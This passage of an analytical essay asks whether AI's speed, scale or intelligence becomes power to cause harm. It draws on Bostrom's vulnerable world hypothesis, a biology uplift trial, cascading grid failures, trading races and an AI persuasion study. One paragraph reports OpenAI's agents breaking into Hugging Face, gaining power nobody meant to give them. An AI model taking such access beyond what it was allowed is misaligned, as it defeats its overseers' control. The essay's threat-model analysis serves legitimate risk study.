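A better thinker may need fewer experiments, though. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week because the bacteria need that long to grow. A researcher could test one compound at a time. If the compounds don't interfere with one another, she could instead put 500 of them in one dish, see whether the bacteria die, and rule out half of the candidates in a week.

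| Method | Longest it can take |
|---|---|
| One compound at a time, in one dish | 999 weeks |
| The same method, with thinking ten times faster | 999 weeks |
| One compound per dish, ten dishes at once | 100 weeks |
| Mixtures of half the remaining compounds, in one dish | 10 weeks |
| Mixtures, in ten dishes at once | 1 week |

For the last row, she numbers the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and assigns one digit to each dish. Each dish gets every compound whose number has a 1 in that dish's digit, so the pattern of dead and living dishes gives the number of the right compound.

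In this search for the right compound among 1,000, thinking faster doesn't shorten the work, using ten times as many dishes cuts the time by a factor of ten, and designing better tests cuts it by a factor of a hundred. But better design has a limit. Nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities, so being sure of finding the right compound takes at least ten tests, unless older data already rule some compounds out. Any answer also takes at least a week, because the bacteria need that long to grow.

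Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that it would make major biological discoveries at least ten times as often as people do, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. In this forecast, enormous advantages in speed, numbers and intelligence make biological progress about ten times faster.

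He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which is at least as fast on average. The reason is a fixed delay at the start. For example, if the first round of experiments and equipment takes three years and progress is then 200 times as fast as today, 100 years of progress would take 3.5 years and 1,000 years of progress would take eight.

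His evidence that ideas are scarcer than laboratory time is that the same few researchers often make several discoveries, and that useful ideas can go unnoticed for years. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This is suggestive, but successful researchers also attract money and talented students, and an overlooked idea looks more obvious afterwards.

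When Amodei's essay appeared on the forum LessWrong, several commenters thought he was too cautious. One doubted that anyone could be confident about the bottlenecks when AI might apply more intellectual labour to a problem than civilisation ever has to any problem. Another suggested that humanlike robots could make experiments at least ten times as fast as having people carry them out. Robots would speed up the handling, but the bacteria would still take a week to grow. A new method that doesn't require growing bacteria would help more, and Amodei himself expects intelligence to overcome many limits over time. Better thinking is therefore much more useful to someone with a decade to prepare than to someone who has to act this month.

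### Power instead of intelligence

In an essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call intelligence a "slippery" concept and examine capability and power instead. They argue that AI's effects depend on power. A model may be capable of running a power station, but it can't do so until somebody connects it to the controls.

In their follow-up guide to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. They add that these limits should lie outside it, which makes the argument partly a recommendation. They also point out that institutions are slow to adopt even useful technology. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

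Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals in a wide range of domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Legg and Hutter's formal measure avoids this result because it puts every agent in the same environments, so nobody gets credit for starting with an army, as some people do in the real world.

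Critics doubt that the outside limits will last. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kalish expects the profit motive and rivalry between the United States and China to push companies past them. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier inventions.

For attacks, a more serious objection is that a capable system may get power that nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In the physical world, such a system would also need a way to do physical work, but Amodei's imagined AI can order materials, control laboratory robots and tell people which experiments to run.

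The more people a harmful plan relies on, the more likely it is that one of them will notice and report it. If a plan needs ten helpers and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. With 50 helpers it is about half a per cent. A more intelligent planner might need fewer helpers, which would be a gain in power from intelligence alone. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability and power are different things, but greater capability can sometimes increase power.

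### A trial with 153 beginners

One large experiment has tested how much AI helps people do physical laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five virology-related tasks. All had the internet and a fully equipped laboratory. A random half could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

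The main outcome was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made people less likely to complete the tasks.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it, but a tenfold gain is far outside the interval.

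AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. It helped less with a task that involved choosing materials, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to learn from video than from text.

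The trial was too small for such a difficult sequence. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to complete it, nearly three times the actual share. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completion.

The result also can't be applied to experts, who might gain more than beginners because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, or less because they already know much of what a model could tell them. Later models may help more. So may greater skill in using them, since 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model an image of their work. On the other hand, the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

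In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, a newer model, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" when run without safeguards. It judged, however, that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial, where most of the beginners lacked practical skill. A well-resourced group can already pay for equipment and experienced staff, so expert advice may be what it lacks. But "significantly" doesn't give a figure, and Anthropic was assessing its own product, so we can't tell from this whether the uplift is nearer to 1.4 or ten.

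### If a cheap and devastating method exists

The evidence so far suggests that physical limits and the need for practical skill reduce the advantage of better thinking. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis describes a case in which they wouldn't. In a 2019 paper, he compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagined, for example, that a weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb had turned out to be easy to make at home.

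For this kind of black ball, the argument has four premises:

1. A method exists that is devastating, cheap and easy to use, and nobody has found it yet.
2. If research continues, somebody will find it.
3. Once it is known, at least a few of the many people able to use it will want to.
4. Governments can't reliably stop all of them in time.

The third premise depends on how many people can act. Suppose one person in ten million would use such a method if they could. If the method takes a large specialist laboratory and only 1,000 people have the means, the chance that at least one of them would use it is 0.01 per cent. The chance rises to about 10 per cent if a million people have the means, and to above 99.99 per cent if 100 million do.

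This is the strongest argument that quality of thought is the most dangerous advantage. Of the four steps of an attack, a black ball by definition makes preparation and access easy, so the difficulty of finding the method is what has protected everyone. Someone who thinks ten times faster about known methods gains little by comparison. Amodei's CRISPR example also supports Bostrom's argument, because if a valuable idea can go unnoticed for 25 years among published facts, so can a terrible one. Faster thinking or more thinkers might also uncover it, but only if more searching is enough.

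Nobody knows whether such a method exists. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The historical record offers limited reassurance. Suppose that people have made 1,000 major inventions and none was a black ball. If each had carried a 0.3 per cent risk, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding one, so we can't rule out a risk of that size. At the same risk, the next 1,000 inventions would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one black ball.

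Another objection is that devastating methods tend to be expensive. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but building the first atomic bombs cost the United States about two billion dollars and took a workforce that peaked at around 130,000. This is only one case, though, and the hypothesis needs only one devastating method to be cheap.

A new method might also fail, and testing it would take time and risk detection. Better understanding reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The scientists who built the Hiroshima bomb were confident enough in its design not to test a complete bomb first, but they had done years of experiments on its parts.

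Critics object most strongly to Bostrom's remedies, which include far more surveillance and much stronger global government. He acknowledges that a government with such powers could itself become a lasting catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm that nobody predicted. Resilience seems wiser for most threats, but it would do little against a black ball, which by definition overwhelms ordinary preparation.

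### From a breach to a collapse

People repair the damage from most successful attacks. Bostrom uses the term "civilisational devastation" for much greater harm, either the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Fifteen per cent of eight billion people is 1.2 billion, or 80 times as many. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and recovered the following year.

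Large outages show what keeps a failure from turning into a collapse.

| Outage | Scale | Time to restore | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, 2015 | About 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | Staff switched the power back on by hand |
| Blackout in Spain and Portugal, 2025 | More than 50 million people | About 16 hours | Neighbouring grids helped with the restart |
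| Faulty CrowdStrike security update, 2024 | 8.5 million computers | 97% within six days | Fewer than 1% of Windows computers had failed |
| Winter storm in Texas, 2021 | More than 4.5 million homes and businesses | Several days | Operators cut off customers to save the grid |
| Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico, 2017 | Almost the whole island | About 11 months | Crews and equipment came from the mainland |

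For a civilisation to collapse, many essential systems have to fail at the same time. Suppose each of twenty regional grids has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given week. The chance that all twenty fail together is one in 10^40. But if they all rely on the same software, and a fault in it disables every grid one week in 10,000, that chance rises to at least one in 10,000. The CrowdStrike update stopped computers in airports, banks and hospitals around the world on the same morning because they all ran the same product. Large numbers of AI agents could also cause simultaneous failures by attacking many organisations at once, which few human groups have the staff to do.

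Failures can also spread from one system to another. In Texas, gas-fired power stations lacked fuel partly because gas facilities had lost their electricity, so each shortage made the other worse. If every failure causes R further failures on average, and R is below 1, the expected total from one initial failure is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

If each failure causes an average of R further failures, one failure leads to a total of two at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9. At R = 1 or above, failures can keep spreading until there are no systems left to disable. Epidemiologists use the same kind of number for how many people each patient infects. Biological attacks worry people more than most others because a disease makes its own copies, so an attacker doesn't have to reach every victim. Grid operators lower R by disconnecting a failing region, and health authorities lower it with vaccines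 and isolation.

Even a vast failure isn't a collapse if people can recover from it quickly. Spain and Portugal lost power for less than a day, and most of their equipment was undamaged. The hurricane in Puerto Rico affected far fewer people but wrecked much of the grid, and researchers at George Washington University estimated that nearly 3,000 more people than usual died in the following six months. The length of an outage can matter more than the number of outages. A hospital with three days of generator fuel can survive ten one-day blackouts if it refuels between them, but not one ten-day blackout.

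Puerto Rico could also get help from elsewhere. In a worldwide failure, no region could send repair crews, and the factories that make spare parts might have no power themselves. Yet people have recovered from terrible losses without outside help. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and Europe's towns, churches and governments mostly survived. Most Europeans then lived close to the fields that fed them, whereas a modern city needs electricity, fuel and communications to bring in its food. To cause a collapse, an attacker would have to keep those systems from recovering for longer than people's reserves last.

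## Weaknesses in markets, public opinion and institutions

Stock exchanges record the time of every order to the microsecond, so researchers can measure the value of a faster reaction time there. Reaction time is different from how fast a system writes or finishes a task.

### Being first

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studies two investments that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract traded in Chicago, and the other is a fund traded in and around New York. When one price moves, the other takes a moment to catch up. A trader who reacts during that gap can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one for an almost certain profit.

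The gaps closed sooner as traders bought faster equipment. According to the Richmond Fed, they lasted a median of 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but stayed equally profitable. Closing them about 14 times as fast didn't change the profit because the traders were racing one another. An exchange processes orders one at a time as they arrive, so whoever comes first takes the profit.

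Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured these races directly. Ordinary market data omit failed attempts to trade, so the economists obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about 350 large British companies over nine weeks in 2015. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about 537 races a day, or one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The average race was worth about £2, which adds up to roughly £107,000 a day across the hundred companies. The economists estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

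Suppose six equally fast firms compete, and each wins a sixth of the races. If one becomes 10 microseconds faster than the rest, it wins nearly all of them, about six times as many as before. Becoming ten times as fast as its rivals would add almost nothing, because it already wins. A tenfold speedup also does little for someone who starts too far behind. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a signal, so a mind that reacted ten times as fast would take 25 milliseconds and still lose practically every race.

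A bigger lead does have some value if the leader uses the extra time to think. In about a fifth of the London races, the winner would have lost money by one second later. A firm with more time might learn to recognise some of these races and stay out of them.

### A five-second pause

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *The Flash Crash*, a journal article, quotes the official finding that a selling program sold about 35,000 E-mini futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $1.9 billion, in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m., the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning. CME Group, which runs the Chicago market where E-minis trade, told investigators that sales of 1,100 contracts then pushed the price down by 12.75 points, or more than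 1 per cent, in about half a second.

At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points, or nearly 4 per cent. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling program kept running until 2:51, while the price was rising. So a brief shortage of buyers was probably a bigger cause of the lowest prices than the amount one firm wanted to sell.

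The five-second pause was at least half a million times as long as the usual winning margin in a London race. During the pause, the fastest sellers couldn't use up the remaining offers to buy, and slower buyers had time to make new ones. A trader who reacts in 10 microseconds and one who takes a full second could both respond before the market reopened. But the pause applied only to the E-mini. A second shortage of buyers was beginning in individual shares, and a few large companies' shares briefly sold for a cent.

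The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), which advised the two main American market regulators, concluded that the five-second pause had worked but doubted that it would always be long enough. Only computers can respond in that time, and many trading firms' programs had shut down until senior staff could review them. If bad news had caused the fall, people would have needed longer to decide what shares were worth.

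Budish and colleagues want to make such pauses permanent. An exchange would collect orders for a tenth of a second, for example, and then match them all at a single price. A trader who is 10 microseconds ahead of a rival would benefit only if the deadline fell between their orders, which would happen about once in 10,000 races.

### When traders use the same AI

Today's language models are far too slow for trading races that last microseconds, but they could still decide what to buy and sell. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She worries that AI agents could worsen a market panic if they respond to the same events in similar ways.

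Suppose 1,000 traders each have a 1 per cent chance of selling everything when a certain piece of news appears. If they decide independently, about ten will sell, and prices will barely move. If they all rely on copies of one model that behave identically, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody sells and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do. The average amount of selling is the same, but only the copies can cause a crash. No single firm would see the danger by examining its own trader. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned more generally in 2025 that firms' collective behaviour can threaten the financial system even if each firm manages its own risks well.

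Some evidence suggests that AI could make markets calmer. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments on herding, in which investors copy one another, with language models instead of people. The models made more rational decisions than people and relied mainly on their private information, so AI advice might lead to fewer price bubbles. However, traders who use the same model can act alike without copying anyone.

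Central banks are now studying this risk. *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Reuters, April 2026) reported that the tests would focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off. In June, the Bank for International Settlements launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to observe AI portfolio managers in a simulated market. Breeden also wants to know whether markets need "circuit breakers or kill switches" that could stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a collapse.

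### Persuading one person

An attacker who can't act before other people decide might try to change what they decide. The most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments involved 6,923 people, who had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

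In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved people's ratings relative to the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in points | AI's lead in points | AI's shift as a multiple |
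|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the human persuaders beat the AI average by more than chance could explain.

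The multiples in the last column depend on a rating scale whose points may not be equal steps. The fourth experiment avoided this problem by measuring how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3p more after talking to AI and 6.6p more after talking to a professional canvasser, so AI raised 3.2 times as much extra money. This ratio is imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The stakes were also low, since people could give at most £1, whereas the canvassers' company had raised an average of about £36 per donor for the same charity in real life.

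### More facts or better arguments

AI's main advantage seems to be how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Under those limits, AI argued about as well as some of the best debaters in the world.

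AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits on length and speed, and 12 with them. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent, and people were largely unable to tell which claims were false. This is a correlation between a few averages, and persuaders who make more claims may differ in other ways, so it doesn't prove that making more claims made them more persuasive. But the limits were part of the experiment, so they did cause AI's effect to fall.

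Tripling the number of claims added only 4.2 points to a shift of about 10, and there can't be much room for another large increase. About 6.5 replies of 294 words each come to some 1,900 words, which take nearly eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute. That is already more than half of a typical conversation. Ten times as many words would take over an hour, and most people would stop reading.

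These results don't show how AI would compare with human persuaders in speech or face to face. The experiments also prevented people from pasting in prepared text, and allowing this might have narrowed the gap.

### How long persuasion lasts

Most of the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, usually about ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. A campaign would therefore need to persuade people shortly before a vote or keep talking to them, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations with AI accumulate.

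In these experiments, no one argued the other side. If opposing effects subtract, AI's 13 points against a debater's 8 would leave a net shift of 5, and AI on both sides would cancel out. Older research suggests that this is roughly right but too simple. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing arguments about urban growth and about tolerating an extremist group. They reported in 2007 that competition changed the arguments' influence without eliminating it, and that an argument's quality mattered more than how often people encountered it.

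Voters in real elections hear many competing messages. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Multiplying that effect by ten would still give zero, but the experiments tested ordinary campaigns, not 14-minute conversations with a well-informed AI.

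### Ten times the skill or ten times the conversations

Suppose a campaign talks once to each of 10,000 voters, with the same chance of winning each vote. Talking to ten times as many voters wins ten times as many votes. Ten times the skill here means ten times the odds of winning each vote.

| Chance of winning a vote | Votes from 10,000 conversations | With ten times the odds | With ten times the conversations |
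|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 99 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 917 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 5,263 | 10,000 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 8,108 | 30,000 |

Holding ten times as many conversations always wins more votes than multiplying the odds of persuading each voter by ten, and many more when persuasion often works, but the campaign must find enough people who are willing to talk. If only 20,000 voters will spend 14 minutes with a chatbot, the campaign can at most double its conversations. With a 10 per cent chance of success in each conversation, it would then win more votes by multiplying the odds by ten.

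AI also has a much bigger advantage over people in how many conversations it can hold than in how persuasive each one is. In the experiments, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of human persuaders. AI's odds of converting an opponent were about two to three times as high. But a canvasser can hold about four 14-minute conversations an hour, while an AI company with enough computers can run thousands at once. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online content already varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive each viewing is.

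Skill matters more when a few people make the decision. Suppose a plan needs the support of three members of a five-person board, and a persuader has an independent 30 per cent chance with each. The plan passes 16 per cent of the time. If the persuader has ten times the odds with each member, it passes 95 per cent of the time. A persuader who can hold 50 conversations instead of five gains much less, because the board has only five members and they have already heard the case.

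### Getting past an institution

Institutions have rules that make persuasion less useful. A bank that pays only after checking the customer's identity is as safe from a brilliant liar as from a clumsy one, provided its staff follow the rule. A court has to hear both sides, so a judge doesn't decide on one persuasive account alone. A junior official who is convinced still can't sign a contract that needs a minister's approval. Capability is therefore not the same as power, although persuading the minister is one way to get power.

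Trust also protects institutions, because it usually takes a long time to earn. The persuaders in the experiments were talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may not have the same advantage over a friend or a family doctor. Thinking ten times faster doesn't make an AI's acquaintance with someone any longer. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so some AI systems may have earned that trust before anyone tries to misuse it.

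Procedures that slow an attacker also slow the response. After the flash crash, regulators produced a preliminary report in 12 days and introduced trading pauses for individual shares within two months, in June 2010. Their final report took 147 days, and the advisory committee's recommendations took 288. Only the five-second pause came fast enough to affect the crash itself, because CME had decided on it in advance.

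An attack that takes only a few minutes can be over long before such an inquiry begins, while one that depends on months of persuasion gives institutions time to react. Some institutions now use delays to counter fast attacks. Since October 2024, for example, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to an extra 72 hours if they suspect fraud. This inconveniences some honest customers, but it gives investigators time to act before a thief gets the money.

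Rules for AI itself are slower still. The Bank of England first surveyed financial firms' use of AI and machine learning in 2019. According to a news report carried by Euronext, the Bank insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient, until Breeden said in June 2026 that they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also said that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months by 2024. If regulators took 288 days to make recommendations after an accident with AI traders, as they did after the flash crash, then at that rate the best models could by then complete tasks about five times as long as the models in the accident could.
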